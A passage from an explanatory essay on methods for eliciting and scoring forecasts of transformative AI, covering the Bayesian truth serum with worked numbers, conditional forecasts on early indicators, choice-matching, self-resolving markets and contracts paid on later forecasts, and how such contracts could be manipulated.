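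Organisers can also use this kind of score to find good forecasters before many questions have settled. In a 2023 study, Atanasov and others scored forecasts on settled questions against the outcomes and those on open questions against the crowd's forecasts. Using both scores predicted forecasters' eventual accuracy better than using their past records alone, although the scores on open questions were very informative in one tournament and barely informative in the other. This method could help organisers choose people to forecast TAI, but it would still favour those who share the crowd's errors.

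### Bayesian truth serum

Under the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives her own answer and predicts the share of respondents who will give each answer. She earns more when her answer is more common than respondents predicted, and when her own predictions are accurate.

Suppose a large group of AI researchers answer a survey question about whether AGI is more likely than not by 2035. They all initially believe that either 60% or 20% of the group think the answer is Yes, with equal probability. Each researcher then treats her own opinion as evidence about the others' opinions. One who thinks the answer is Yes now considers the 60% case 75% likely and expects half of the answers to be Yes, while one who thinks it is No considers that case 33% likely and expects a third to be Yes.

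If 60% of the researchers actually believe the answer is Yes, the geometric mean of the predictions for Yes is 42.5%. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its mean predicted share, so Yes scores ln(0.60/0.425), or 0.34.

| True opinion of the group | Score for answering Yes | Score for answering No |
|---|---|---|
| 60% think Yes | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% think Yes | −0.59 | 0.24 |

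A researcher who thinks Yes gives the first row a 75% chance, so she expects to score 0.11 by answering Yes and −0.19 by answering No. A researcher who thinks No expects to score 0.05 by answering No and −0.28 by answering Yes. Both expect to score highest by answering honestly, provided the others do too.

The example depends on everyone starting with the same belief about the group and drawing the same conclusion from the same opinion. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, data from several studies show that people often start with very different beliefs. The original method also needs a fixed list of answers and a large group, so that the share of people giving each answer is meaningful and one person can't change it much. Later versions work with as few as two people but tend to be more complicated.

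The truth serum rewards sincere answers, whether or not they are correct. If 60% of researchers wrongly expect AGI by 2035, they will earn more than the colleagues who are right. The truth serum could still help a survey organiser who suspects that researchers are hiding their views, because it can reward an unpopular answer.

Most experiments have used the intimidation method, so they tested only the effect of promising people that honesty would be rewarded. In one set of trials by Weaver and Prelec, people claimed to recognise fewer made-up names when they received this promise. In a trial without the promise, participants' accuracy also improved as they saw their scores. Both findings suggest that the scoring method can discourage careless claims, but recognising a name is much easier than forecasting AI.

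Researchers have also tried the Bayesian truth serum on long-term energy prices. It gave high scores to experts who predicted a moderate or a very large rise in Australian oil prices, but a negative score to those who predicted a rise in between. These scores make no sense as measures of accuracy and suggest the experts did not meet the method's assumptions. According to MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, researchers there have also applied the method to political forecasting. There seems to be no published test on AI timelines.

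Simpler methods of this type have had mixed results. In a repeated game in 2014, players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more than honest ones, and a flat fee produced more truthful reports. A 2025 experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee was more encouraging. Participants had to guess which of two boxes of marbles was the correct one, and could do an unpaid task to see a marble from the correct box. Those who bet on the correct box did the most extra work, those who bet on other people's choices did less, and those on a flat fee did the least. Betting on other people's answers can therefore motivate people to look for information, but seemingly less than betting on the truth does.

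### Early indicators

Organisers can also ask about something that will happen soon and use the answer to estimate the chance of TAI. Benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and economic growth are possible indicators. Suppose the indicator is whether US output per hour grows by at least 4% in 2028, and a market gives this a 20% chance. Forecasters say that TAI by 2040 is 60% likely if it happens and 15% likely if it doesn't. The law of total probability gives

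0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 15% = 24%.

The estimate weights the two conditional forecasts, 60% and 15%, by the chance that each will apply. If the 60% should have been 70%, the estimate rises by only 2 points, to 26%. If the 15% should have been 25%, it rises by 8 points, to 32%. A ten-point error in the market price of 20% would change it by 4.5 points. The market therefore pays people to get the 20% right, but the estimate is most sensitive to the 15%, which nobody can check until 2040.

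A group with a mistaken theory of how growth leads to TAI could forecast growth perfectly and still be wrong about TAI. Breaking the path into shorter steps would let organisers test part of the theory sooner. For example, they could ask in 2026 how likely a 2030 milestone is if an earlier one happens by 2028. But small errors at each step compound. Suppose TAI requires four steps, and forecasters give each an 80% chance once the previous one has happened. If the right figure is 70%, they will put the chance of completing all four at 41% instead of 24%.

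Conditional forecasts can also mislead people who read them as predictions of cause and effect. Karger and colleagues point out that someone who believes mask mandates save lives might still predict more deaths if a government introduces one, because governments are more likely to do so in a bad outbreak. Similarly, TAI might be more likely if Congress passes a strict AI law, because rapid progress makes such a law more likely. The law of total probability still holds for these forecasts, but they don't show how passing the AI law would affect the chance of TAI.

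Christiano treated the Olympiad gold medal as an early indicator of TAI. The result tested his forecast of the contest, but not whether the medal is an early indicator of TAI.

Choice-matching, a method from 2019, is designed to reward honest answers to the long-range question. Suppose Anna doubts that AGI will arrive by 2050. She answers that question and forecasts a 2028 milestone. Her reward depends partly on her own score for the milestone and partly on the average score of people who gave the same answer about 2050. If she expects other sceptics to forecast the milestone best, she can expect the highest reward by answering honestly. But a sceptic could expect rapid progress until 2028 and a long delay afterwards. That person would expect non-sceptics to forecast the milestone better, and so would have a reason to misreport their view about 2050.

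A study in Warsaw shows how easily this link can fail. It matched people's willingness to pay for solar panels with how much they would give to reforestation. Only 54% of respondents thought the two went together, and 25% thought that people who would pay more for solar panels would give less to reforestation.

*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide system for forecasts up to 2050 that would combine early indicators with methods based on other people's answers. AGI is one of its main concerns. Forecasters would receive provisional rewards until the facts were available, and could earn a share of the reward for later forecasts that drew on theirs. The proposal sensibly keeps provisional scores separate from confirmed ones, but nobody has tested it.

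### Contracts on later forecasts

A contract could also pay according to what forecasters say at a later date. For example, it could pay $1 multiplied by the probability that Metaculus shows on 1 October 2028 for AGI by 2040. If Metaculus shows 45%, the contract pays 45 cents. Traders would wait two years instead of up to 14, and interest on their positions could cover much of the cost of tying up their money.

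Suppose a contract pays one cent for each percentage point of the probability of AGI that Metaculus shows in 2028. If Metaculus forecasters use all the available evidence well, nobody can predict whether their probability will rise or fall, so the expected payout matches today's best estimate for AGI. But if the forecasters have a lasting bias, traders can profit by predicting it. A trader who gives AGI a 15% chance but expects Metaculus to show 45% in 2028 should pay up to 45 cents. She can expect to profit from her own view only if she thinks other forecasters will adopt it by then.

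*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that doesn't need an outside forecast. The market has some chance of closing after each report, and nearly everyone's payment depends on how well they predicted the final report. Later forecasters have seen more information, so the final report should be a reasonable substitute for the truth. But if the early reports share an error and nobody has evidence against it, the final report will probably repeat it.

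Two experiments have tested markets that pay traders according to the market's own prices. In the first, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and these markets were as accurate as ordinary ones. But many participants failed a comprehension check, so they may not have realised that the markets differed. In the second, which had only 78 participants, the markets that paid on their own prices were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones, and did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. No one seems to have published a test on AI questions.

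Any payment based on a published forecast also gives traders a reason to manipulate the forecast. Someone who holds 10,000 of the Metaculus contracts gains $100 for each percentage point the forecast rises. If 15 people have answered and the site shows a plain median, four extra accounts with very high answers would move it from the eighth-lowest answer to the tenth-lowest. With 1,900 forecasters, a comparable shift would take about 500 accounts. If the contract paid on a market price instead, a trader could place a large order just before the deadline to push the price up or down. Using the average price over several weeks or a random closing time would make such manipulation harder.

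Surveys are harder to flood with false answers when the organisers choose the respondents, but people involved in a survey may know the results early. If a contract had depended on AI Impacts' latest survey, anyone who saw the answers in the 21 months before publication could have traded on them.
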